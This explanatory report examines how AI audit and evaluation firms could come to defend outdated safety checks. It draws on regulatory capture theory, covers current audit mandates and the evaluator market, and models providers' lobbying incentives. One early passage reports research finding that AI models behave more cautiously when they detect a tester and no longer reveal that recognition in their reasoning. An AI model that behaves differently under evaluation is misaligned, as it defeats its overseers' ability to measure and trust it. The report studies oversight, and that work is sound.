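# How AI audit and assurance industries could come to resist changes to safety rules

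## Who checks AI systems, who pays, and how a check becomes a rule

In AI assurance, an outside party examines an AI system, or a developer's claims about it, and reports, based on evidence, whether it meets stated criteria. Until recently, this was voluntary for developers. In 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. That same year, six technology companies promised the White House that they would hire one sooner, and members of Congress introduced a bill that would create a similar duty nationwide. Outside checking is a much older business in finance, product safety and computer security. Critics of those industries have long complained that firms that earn their income from a particular check will defend it after it stops being useful, and the same complaint may come to apply to AI.

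Suppose a state requires every developer of a large model to pay an outside firm to test it once a year. The firm gives the model a fixed set of dangerous requests and counts how many it refuses. Firms hire staff and write software for the test, and companies that buy AI systems begin to ask for a certificate that the model passed. After three years almost every model passes, partly because newer models can detect the test. A government institute with nothing to sell compares the scores with how the models behave in ordinary use and finds no relation. A legislator then proposes to drop the requirement, and several firms stand to lose most of their income.

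The case is invented, but researchers have already seen how such a test might fail. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Krywko, describes work that Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported in August 2026. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work for an AI company. In their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer, older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, so a tester is less likely to notice that the model is behaving differently for the test.

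If the firms in the invented case fight the repeal, they are lobbying, whether or not they succeed. Even if the test stays in force, they may not be the reason, since the legislature may never get round to the bill. In this report, a check is outdated if a body with no stake in selling it has found that it no longer measures the risk it was written for. Lock-in is the survival of an outdated check for any reason, including habit, contracts and the cost of switching. Entrenchment is the narrower case in which the check survives because those who profit from it defended it. Entrenchment would be a form of regulatory capture, the bending of rules toward a private interest and away from the public one.

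### What the checkers do, and for whom

An audit is a form of assurance in which an auditor compares an organisation's records, controls and conduct with written criteria and signs a conclusion. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone write malware or whether it deceives its users. In certification, the checker issues a certificate that a product or organisation meets a standard. The certificate is usually valid for a limited period, and the holder shows it to customers. "Check" here means any specific test, audit step or certificate that a rule, contract or buyer requires.

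An evaluation produces a measurement. It becomes assurance when an outsider compares the result with a criterion and reports a conclusion, which can be no better than the measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A careful auditor may therefore report correctly that a developer ran every test it had promised, and the public may still learn nothing about the model.

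Checking an AI system involves four parties. A standard-setter writes the criteria or procedures. An assurance provider, which may be a firm or a non-profit, applies them. The client is the organisation being examined. The relying public is everyone who acts on the result without seeing the evidence: investors, customers, regulators, and people the system might harm. In the client-pays model, the client chooses and pays its assurance provider, as companies do with their financial auditors.

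Supporters of AI audits often answer worries about this model by saying that auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the books of the energy company Enron. That example is relevant to false reports but less so to outdated checks, because a firm that runs a useless test exactly as the rule prescribes has reported nothing false and puts its reputation at little risk.

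*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest plan for the field so far. It uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. In a frontier AI audit, as the plan defines it, outsiders with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and judge how well its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. The plan has four levels of audit. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, covers more of the organisation and takes fewer of its statements on trust. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage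 and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it.

### The market in December 2026

Several trades with different histories are converging on this work, and they draw their income from different places.

| Provider | Work that bears on AI | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and Transluce | Tests of dangerous abilities and of misbehaviour; reviews of developers' risk reports | Mainly donors and grant-makers |
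| Consultancies, such as Accenture and Booz Allen | Model testing, including attempts to break safeguards | The client |
| Security auditors | Attempted break-ins; reports and certificates on data protection | The client |
| Accounting firms, such as Deloitte and KPMG | Audits of accounts and of internal controls; possible entrants to AI audit | The client |
| EU notified bodies, which member states designate to assess products before sale | Assessment of some high-risk AI systems | The manufacturer |
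| Insurers | Deciding whether to cover AI losses, at what price, and after which checks | The policyholder, through the premium |

Unlike the other parties, insurers lose money when a check misses a risk, which gives them a reason to abandon an uninformative check.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It still needs their permission to see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

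*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of the agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He welcomes the programme but judges that it falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive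 to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Anthropic has gone further on access. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that evaluators from Accenture, a consultancy, will work inside the company, and that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

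A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR was also getting employee-like access. It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may not meet the second condition, because it is both a supplier to Anthropic and a heavy user of its product. But Accenture is a very large company, and the fees it earns from Anthropic may be too small a part of its revenue to make it dependent.

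Most AI assurance work is still designed for each client, so an evaluator loses little when one test goes out of use. A firm that has sold the same certificate a thousand times would lose a product line. This suggests that few AI assurance providers yet have a particular check worth defending, but that the incentive will grow if the work becomes standardised. It is unclear who would then get the business. Curi describes a contest over which organisations will become accepted evaluators. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading developers, and staff do move between the groups and the developers. Defenders of the groups reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluation.

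### Where the demand comes from

The demand with the nearest deadline is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control in the two-page document. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team verify that the monitoring works, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether it works, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the faults. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

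On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates to the pledges, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a meeting of the board committee by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

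The auditor's task is also unclear. Mascellino describes it as assessing whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the December statement describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that inspects controls, a laboratory that tests models and a service that monitors them continuously could each claim to fit one of these descriptions. OpenAI already counts its November agreements, four pilot studies with different aims, toward its commitments under the accord.

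Illinois has made AI audits a legal duty. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers in this way, and the first to require them to retain an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to verification. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for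 later modifications. The audit duty applies only to "large frontier developers".

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summary mentions rules on the auditor's access and on how developers must report, retain and publish the results. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the profession the statute describes does not exist. Krywko likewise found no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, which few organisations could supply. Whoever carries out the first Illinois audits will probably determine much of what such an audit involves.

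Two other states have begun work on rules for AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on some of the bills. Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to study how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California's SB 813 calls for working groups to develop standards and procedures, and its companion, AB 1405, sets up a state registry and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

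The European Union's AI Act is already law, but amendments in 2026 delayed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Before selling such a system, a developer must show that it meets the act's requirements. For most uses on the high-risk list, the developer may do this assessment itself. A notified body must be involved for some biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices where EU law already requires one. The act leaves most technical detail to European standards bodies, so what a notified body tests for depends largely on documents outside the act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must evaluate their models, but notified bodies play no part in those evaluations.

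The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, is still a proposal. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit provision on 15 September 2026, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the measure as a duty to embed outside evaluators in the development process, which is a different service from a yearly audit and might go to different sellers. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

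Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She said someone must also set measurement standards, tell those affected when a system fails a check, and make the developer fix the problems testers find. Unless it is clear who does each of these, she warned, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

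### Four ways a check comes to bind

If lawmakers name a check in a statute, only they can remove it, which requires a sponsor, committee time and a majority. The check stays in force until they act, so its defenders need only delay. How much becomes hard to change depends on the statute's wording. The Illinois act fixes the yearly audit and the figure of 10^26 operations, but it leaves each developer to write its own safety framework and update it every year. A developer could therefore drop an outdated test at the next update while the audit continued. If an act named the test, dropping it would also require lawmakers to amend the act.

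A rule can also incorporate a check by reference, by citing a standard that another body wrote. US federal agencies that do this adopt a specific edition, and a later edition binds no one until the agency amends its rule. In the EU, a product that follows a standard the European Commission has recognised for the purpose is presumed to meet the law. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have more to prove. To remove an outdated check by this route, the standard-setter usually has to revise its text and a public authority has to accept the revision, and either step can cause delay. According to the Transparency Coalition, US state lawmakers are already using the voluntary AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body, as a baseline for legislation. The institute is now updating that framework, and a statute that copied the current text would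 not change with it.

Buyers and insurers can demand a check by contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write frontier audits into their purchasing rules and to require AI companies that sell to them to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. A private buyer can drop such a demand on its own at the next renewal, but the developer still needs the certificate as long as other customers want it, so the check disappears only after many buyers have separately dropped it. Officials also have a reason to keep a familiar requirement, because they may be blamed if they waive it and something later goes wrong.

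Finally, a check can become custom. Developers publish certain test results with each new model because their competitors do, and Curi notes that parts of the present evaluation system grew out of marketing. Developers can end a custom without a vote or a change of contract, so it is legally the easiest of the four to undo, though a developer that stops alone may look as if it has something to hide. Customs can also become more binding. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and the document leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that the plan is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers.

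A check that becomes a rule by any of these routes can remain in force after it stops being useful, even if no provider has done anything to keep it. The age of a requirement is therefore poor evidence of entrenchment. A record of what providers asked for and how rule-makers responded would be better evidence.

### What providers ask of rule-makers

Providers' requests to rule-makers come in four kinds. A provider may ask them to keep a check that they are thinking of dropping or replacing. It may ask them to extend a check to more clients, for example from the largest developers to all developers. It may ask them to reserve the work for providers with a licence or professional qualification. Or it may ask for lighter oversight of providers themselves, with fewer inspections or smaller penalties.

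Only a request to keep an existing check directly resists changing it. A request to extend the check to more clients creates new business and can accompany a proposal for a better test, but each added client increases the income at stake if someone later wants to remove the check. Reserving the work for a particular group protects the sellers more than the method, and it slows change when people outside that group have a better method. California's registry, for example, prescribes no particular test, but a laboratory with a new one will have to register before it can sell it as an audit. Lighter oversight slows change indirectly, because it leaves fewer people in a position to discover that a check is out of date.

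*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions and AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from more auditing, though the contributors do not each endorse every claim in it. Its advice on government purchasing calls for auditing to be extended. But it also recommends that audit findings lapse automatically once their assumptions fail and that a new body oversee the auditors, which would work against keeping existing rules unchanged or making them lighter.

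## The case that firms will defend the checks they sell

Few AI assurance providers have a standard product to defend yet, but several economists and political scientists have given reasons to expect an industry to resist change once its product is compulsory and profitable. Although they wrote mostly about truckers, farmers, doctors and inspection firms, their reasoning applies to any seller whose income depends on a rule.

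### Why an industry might want rules

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, and they treated harmful rules as mistakes or as side effects of pursuing some other goal. A government can compel people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler listed four ways an industry may want it to use that power: to pay the industry a subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, and fix prices. He expected most industries to prefer keeping competitors out over receiving a subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

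One of Stigler's examples was limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from American railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers had more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. The comparison does not prove that railways obtained the limits, and concern about road damage would explain the effect of road quality equally well. But lawmakers with only that concern would have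 had no reason to count the stations a truck served.

A provider that asks lawmakers to reserve AI audits for licensed firms is likewise trying to keep out competitors, and one that opposes a new test is holding back a substitute. Stigler also explained why legislators might agree. Voters have little reason to study a rule that costs each of them a few dollars, but an industry with millions at stake will support the opponent of any legislator who refuses it. People who rely on an outdated AI test have even less reason to complain, because they may not know that it has stopped working. ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on competition and regulation, traces Stigler's point about voters and industry to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups of producers organise more easily than large groups of consumers.

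Stigler stated his thesis too broadly. An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, citing its sentence about industries acquiring regulation. The economist Sam Peltzman has since offered a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he points out that even rules that do good on balance can favour established companies. Large drug makers can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than small ones can, and the cost of complying with the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. The argument that firms will defend the checks they sell needs only this milder version. Lawmakers may introduce a test for good reasons and it may work for years, but its sellers may still fight to keep it afterwards.

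In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalls joining a US federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose the costly ones, and that some feared he and his colleagues would get rid of those rules. Yandle concluded that firms and workers want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully made rule can give it to them while the public sees only the rule's official purpose.

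Yandle named his theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. If a legislator proposes to drop an outdated AI test, the companies selling it may find similar allies in safety groups, which sell nothing themselves but worry that no other test will replace it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private over public rule-making for AI, has applied the theory to AI safety rules, though with AI developers as the bootleggers. It adds that such alliances need not be cynical, because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains why such an alliance might form but offers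 no way to predict which alliances will win.

In all these accounts, the companies that seek or defend a rule are mostly the ones that have to obey it, or their competitors. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party, the intermediary, such as an auditor, certifier or rating agency, which stands between the regulator and the regulated organisation. Capture can then take more forms. A company may dominate the auditor it pays, for instance by threatening to hire another. An intermediary may also come to dominate the regulator, which matters most for entrenchment. Abbott and colleagues expect auditors and similar firms to press for rules that increase demand for their services and to oppose rules that reduce it, while presenting their advice as a way to improve monitoring.

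They also expect intermediaries to influence what a check measures. Inspection firms prefer auditing documents to making field visits, because documents are cheaper to inspect and give more consistent results. The firms therefore urge regulators to adopt requirements that an inspector can verify on paper. An AI auditor could similarly prefer confirming that a developer ran a test to finding out whether the test predicts how the model behaves.

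### How a test acquires defenders

These theories imply that a required test, such as the hypothetical state's yearly test of how many dangerous requests a model refuses, would go through several stages. This is a prediction, because no required AI test is old enough to have gone through all of them.

A provider that sells a test hires people who know it, writes software to send the requests and score the answers, and builds up a record of past results. This investment gives the provider a reason to defend the test, because each further run is cheap while a replacement would require new spending. The money already spent is not itself a reason, since it is gone whether or not the test survives. Employees have a similar reason to defend the test, because their experience with it is worth less to an employer that does not sell it.

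Once the law requires a test, persuading rule-makers becomes more valuable to the provider than persuading clients. Clients who learn that a voluntary test no longer works can stop buying it, but they must buy a required test from someone, whatever they think of it. Evidence that the test no longer works then reduces the provider's sales only if it leads to a change in the rule.

Such requirements can spread for reasons that have little to do with how well a check works. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as audits spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability. Power recalls in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) that critics asked how the effects of all this auditing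 persist. His answer was a model of the audit trail, the records that let a checker trace what an organisation did. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) sets out how audit trails help create the conditions for more auditing, although Power allows that they may also add value. In the invented state, developers would start to log refusals because the auditor asks for them, and those logs would make refusals easier to test next time than anything else.

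Providers that sell the same test also have a reason to form a trade body, which can train testers, collect statistics and answer government consultations. Most members will sell the current test, because the law makes clients buy it, and a laboratory with a better test will have few votes. The body may therefore favour the current test even if nobody set it up to do so.

Some people who work for audit firms will probably join the committees that write standards, because committees need people who understand the test, and those who run it every day understand it best. Their employers can treat the time as a business expense, while a university researcher who has found a flaw in the test may be unable to spend years in meetings. Abbott and colleagues observe that intermediaries often know better than the regulator what changes a rule needs. In such cases, the intermediaries can end up leading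 the official rule-makers.

Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, explains why a regulator's dependence on a private checker tends to grow. The longer officials rely on a checker, the less they invest in the ability to do its work themselves, and the more normal the arrangement seems. Dependence is greatest when the regulator needs the service and cannot get it elsewhere. Kruck studies credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Financial regulators had long used these grades in their own rules. After the financial crisis, American regulators tried to stop, but they found few good substitutes, and investors kept using the ratings. Kruck suggests that closer supervision may even have strengthened the agencies by confirming their official role.

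This process does not require the agencies to lobby, so on its own it is evidence of lock-in, not entrenchment. It could still make lobbying more effective, because a regulator that depends on a provider has few other experts to consult when the provider objects to a change.

When someone proposes a replacement for the refusal test, the firms that sell the test can oppose the change without claiming that the old test works well. They can ask for more evidence about the new one, a longer transition, or results that remain comparable with those of earlier years. Any of these requests may be reasonable, but if the statute names the old test, each also keeps it in force a little longer. Officials may be receptive for their own reasons, since a familiar test with a fixed pass mark is a simple, uniform rule. Yandle found that regulators tend to prefer such rules, which are easier to enforce and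 leave them fewer decisions to get wrong.

### Belief and interest

A provider that defends its test may sincerely believe in it. People who think a test is valuable are more likely to take a job running it, and those who lose faith in it are more likely to leave. Those who stay see the faults the test finds and seldom hear about the ones it misses, so their experience can make them more confident even as the test becomes less useful. An expert who cares only about safety could therefore give legislators the same arguments for keeping the test as one who cares only about fees.

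The expert may also be right. New tests have their own faults, and the people who run the old tests are often best placed to find them. A rule-maker who ignored everyone with a financial interest would lose much of the available knowledge.

It is easier to tell whether a provider is acting from belief or self-interest when the two would lead it to take different positions. A provider is more likely to be sincere if it supports a change that will cost it money, or defends a check that only its competitors sell. Sincerity is also more likely if the provider said in advance what result would persuade it to abandon the test, because that makes it harder to find new reasons for keeping the test later. If a provider's doubts about a replacement disappear as soon as it gets permission to sell it, self-interest is the more likely explanation, though the provider may have learned something in the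 meantime. An outdated check can become entrenched whether or not its sellers are sincere, and their sincerity does not make it protect the public any better.

### What a provider would pay to keep a check

A calculation with invented figures shows how large the incentive could be and when it would reverse. Suppose a provider sells a required check to 200 clients for $60,000 a year each, with a 40% profit margin. Its annual profit is $4.8 million on revenue of $12 million, which comes to $24 million in profit over five years, ignoring tax and interest.

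A rule-maker then proposes a new check. The provider would have to spend $6 million on staff and software, and it expects to keep only half of its clients, at the same price and profit margin. Its profit over five years would fall from $24 million to $12 million before the cost of retooling and $6 million after it, a loss of $18 million.

Lobbying rarely decides whether a rule changes, but it may shift the odds. If a campaign would lower the chance of the change by five percentage points, for example from 50% to 45%, it is worth 5% of the $18 million at stake, or $0.9 million, to the provider. The campaign is a good investment if it costs less than that.

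Now suppose the new check is more demanding, and the provider expects to keep all its clients and charge them twice as much at the same margin. It would earn $48 million, or $42 million after retooling. That is $18 million more than it makes from the old check, so it would pay up to $0.9 million to make the change five percentage points more likely.

The dividing line between the two cases follows from the same figures. Let *s* be the share of clients the provider keeps and *p* the new price divided by the old one. In millions of dollars, the new check brings in 24 × *s* × *p* − 6, and the old one brings in 24. The provider opposes the change when

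24 × *s* × *p* − 6 < 24, or *s* × *p* < 1.25.

In the first case the product is 0.5, and in the second it is 2. A provider that kept every client at the old price would have a product of 1 and would still oppose the change, because it would have to pay for retooling without earning more. If it kept only half its clients, it would need to charge two and a half times the old price to benefit from the change.

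More generally, the threshold is 1 plus the retooling cost divided by the profit from the old check. A rule-maker that paid for the retooling would lower it to 1. If the provider looked ten years ahead instead of five, the threshold would fall to 1.125, since the same cost would be spread over more years of profit. The calculation also assumes a constant margin. If the new check instead cost no more to perform than the old one, a provider that kept all its clients would break even with a price rise of 10% rather than 25%. A provider that could not offer the new check at all would lose the whole $24 million, and a five-point shift in the odds would be worth $1.2 million to it.

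A provider's financial interest does not depend on whether the old or new test works. It has the same reason to oppose a better test as a worse one, so its opposition is no evidence that the existing test is outdated. Above the threshold, it has a reason to push for a new and more expensive test even if the old one is still sound. Yandle noticed a similar reversal in the American telephone monopoly, AT&T. Microwave links, computers and satellites created businesses with better prospects for growth and profit than its protected one. Regulation barred AT&T from entering them, which weakened its demand for protection.

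### Four firms and forty

A provider that pays for a campaign to preserve an old check also helps its competitors, who keep their income from the check whether or not they contributed. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, explains that the incentive to act shrinks as a group grows. If the members are identical, each receives half the benefit of its own lobbying in a group of two, a tenth in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million.

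Suppose that four providers like the one in the example share a market of 800 clients and would together lose $72 million from the change. A joint campaign costs $600,000 and lowers the chance of the change by five percentage points, and a smaller campaign has a proportionally smaller effect. In a second market, forty equal providers share the same number of clients and the same total loss.

| For each provider | Four firms | Forty firms |
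|---|---|---|
| Clients | 200 | 20 |
| Loss if the check changes | $18 million | $1.8 million |
| Value of the full campaign | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Equal share of its cost | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Value lost if this provider alone stops paying | $225,000 | $2,250 |

With four firms, a firm that stopped paying would save $150,000 but lose $225,000 because the campaign would shrink by a quarter, so it does better to keep paying. Any one of the four would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign alone. With forty firms, a firm that stopped paying would save $15,000 and lose only $2,250. All forty would be better off if everyone paid, but each has a reason to let the others pay.

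The figures for forty firms are based on the assumption that small providers could retool at a tenth of the cost. If each had to spend the full $6 million, it would probably give up the business instead and lose all of the $2.4 million it earns from the old check. The campaign would then be worth $120,000 to each provider, still far too little for one of them to fund it alone.

Olson argued that large groups can overcome this problem by offering selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive. Associations of doctors and lawyers, for example, give their members access to professional publications, certification, referrals and insurance. A trade body for AI auditors could offer training and insurance in the same way and spend part of the fees on lobbying, even if its members joined only for the training.

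Differences in firm size can also solve the problem. If one of the forty firms had half the market, it would stand to lose $36 million, and the campaign would be worth $1.8 million to it. It would pay for the campaign itself, and the other 39 would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The number of firms in a market is therefore a poor guide to whether they will lobby, unless one also knows how large the biggest are.

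Experiments give another reason for caution. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory tests with groups of up to 100 people, in which each person's contribution made almost no difference to the result. The large groups still provided a shared benefit about as well as small ones. Companies, unlike laboratory subjects, have budgets to justify, but the result suggests that forty providers might cooperate more than the calculation implies.

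The providers' clients may organise as well, and Stigler thought this could decide the outcome. He argued that a small occupation working for a single industry with few employers has difficulty getting a licensing law, because those employers can easily unite against it, while an occupation that serves everyone meets no organised opposition. Only the veterinarians in his sample had a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. The first AI auditors in Illinois will be closer to the veterinarians, since the law requires audits only of large frontier developers, a few companies that are mostly much richer than the firms that might audit them. Providers would be in a stronger political position if audits later became compulsory for thousands of ordinary businesses, each paying too little to make opposition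 worthwhile.

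## The case that the checkers are not the obstacle

Some critics of the AI industry expect that if AI rules fail, frontier developers will be responsible, not audit firms. They argue that developers are much richer than their likely auditors, and can lobby to weaken the rules and choose lenient auditors. Supporters of private regulation also doubt that audit firms will hold rules back, but for a different reason. They argue that firms competing for clients earn more by improving their tests than by defending old ones, and that a firm can update a test much faster than a legislature can amend a law. The critics, however, think competition for clients makes checks more lenient.

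### How developers influence the rules

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about AI companies' influence on American policy. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence rules and asked which mattered most in AI.

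The experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A developer can do this by publishing a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then use as their starting point. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. Most of the experts feared this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed using rules to affect competition, which had been Stigler's main concern. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

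Wei and colleagues also cite a count showing that the number of Washington lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Their interviewees mentioned private checkers mainly as targets of influence. One expert thought that companies might sway auditors indirectly, because both attend and speak at the same events. But Wei and colleagues asked about companies that build and use AI, so their results cannot show that auditors do not lobby. The interviews also took place two years before Illinois required frontier developers to hire auditors, when auditors had little to defend.

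In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation, in five categories that range from lobbying to evading existing laws. They then looked for these in 100 news articles, 25 chosen at random from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had chosen identical labels for only 21 articles and had no label in common for 35.

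Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances in 89 of the 100 articles. In about half the articles, they also found a stock argument for the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from their own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. They also say their results cannot show whether any of these efforts changed a rule, so the study is better evidence of the variety of methods developers use than of how often those methods succeed.

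Birhane and colleagues list independent audits among the ways to resist the industry's influence, so they see auditors as part of the remedy. Neither study measures what audit firms spend or ask for, so the claim that developers would outweigh them rests mainly on the difference in wealth between the two industries.

### Who picks the checker

Developers can also influence a check without lobbying, by choosing who carries it out. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may resort to "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work, and that expectation can bias the report without the auditor noticing.

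The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. In other fields, Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor is usually considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord, and charged them equally, would earn about 17% of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

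They also list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well these options work. Some evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories' environmental auditors reported more accurately after researchers changed how they were chosen and paid.

Non-profits can avoid the payment problem. METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no funding from frontier labs. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Developers have, however, given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model.

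Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic can withdraw at any time. METR has been open about such limits. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Evaluators now have more freedom to publish, but developers still decide how much access to offer.

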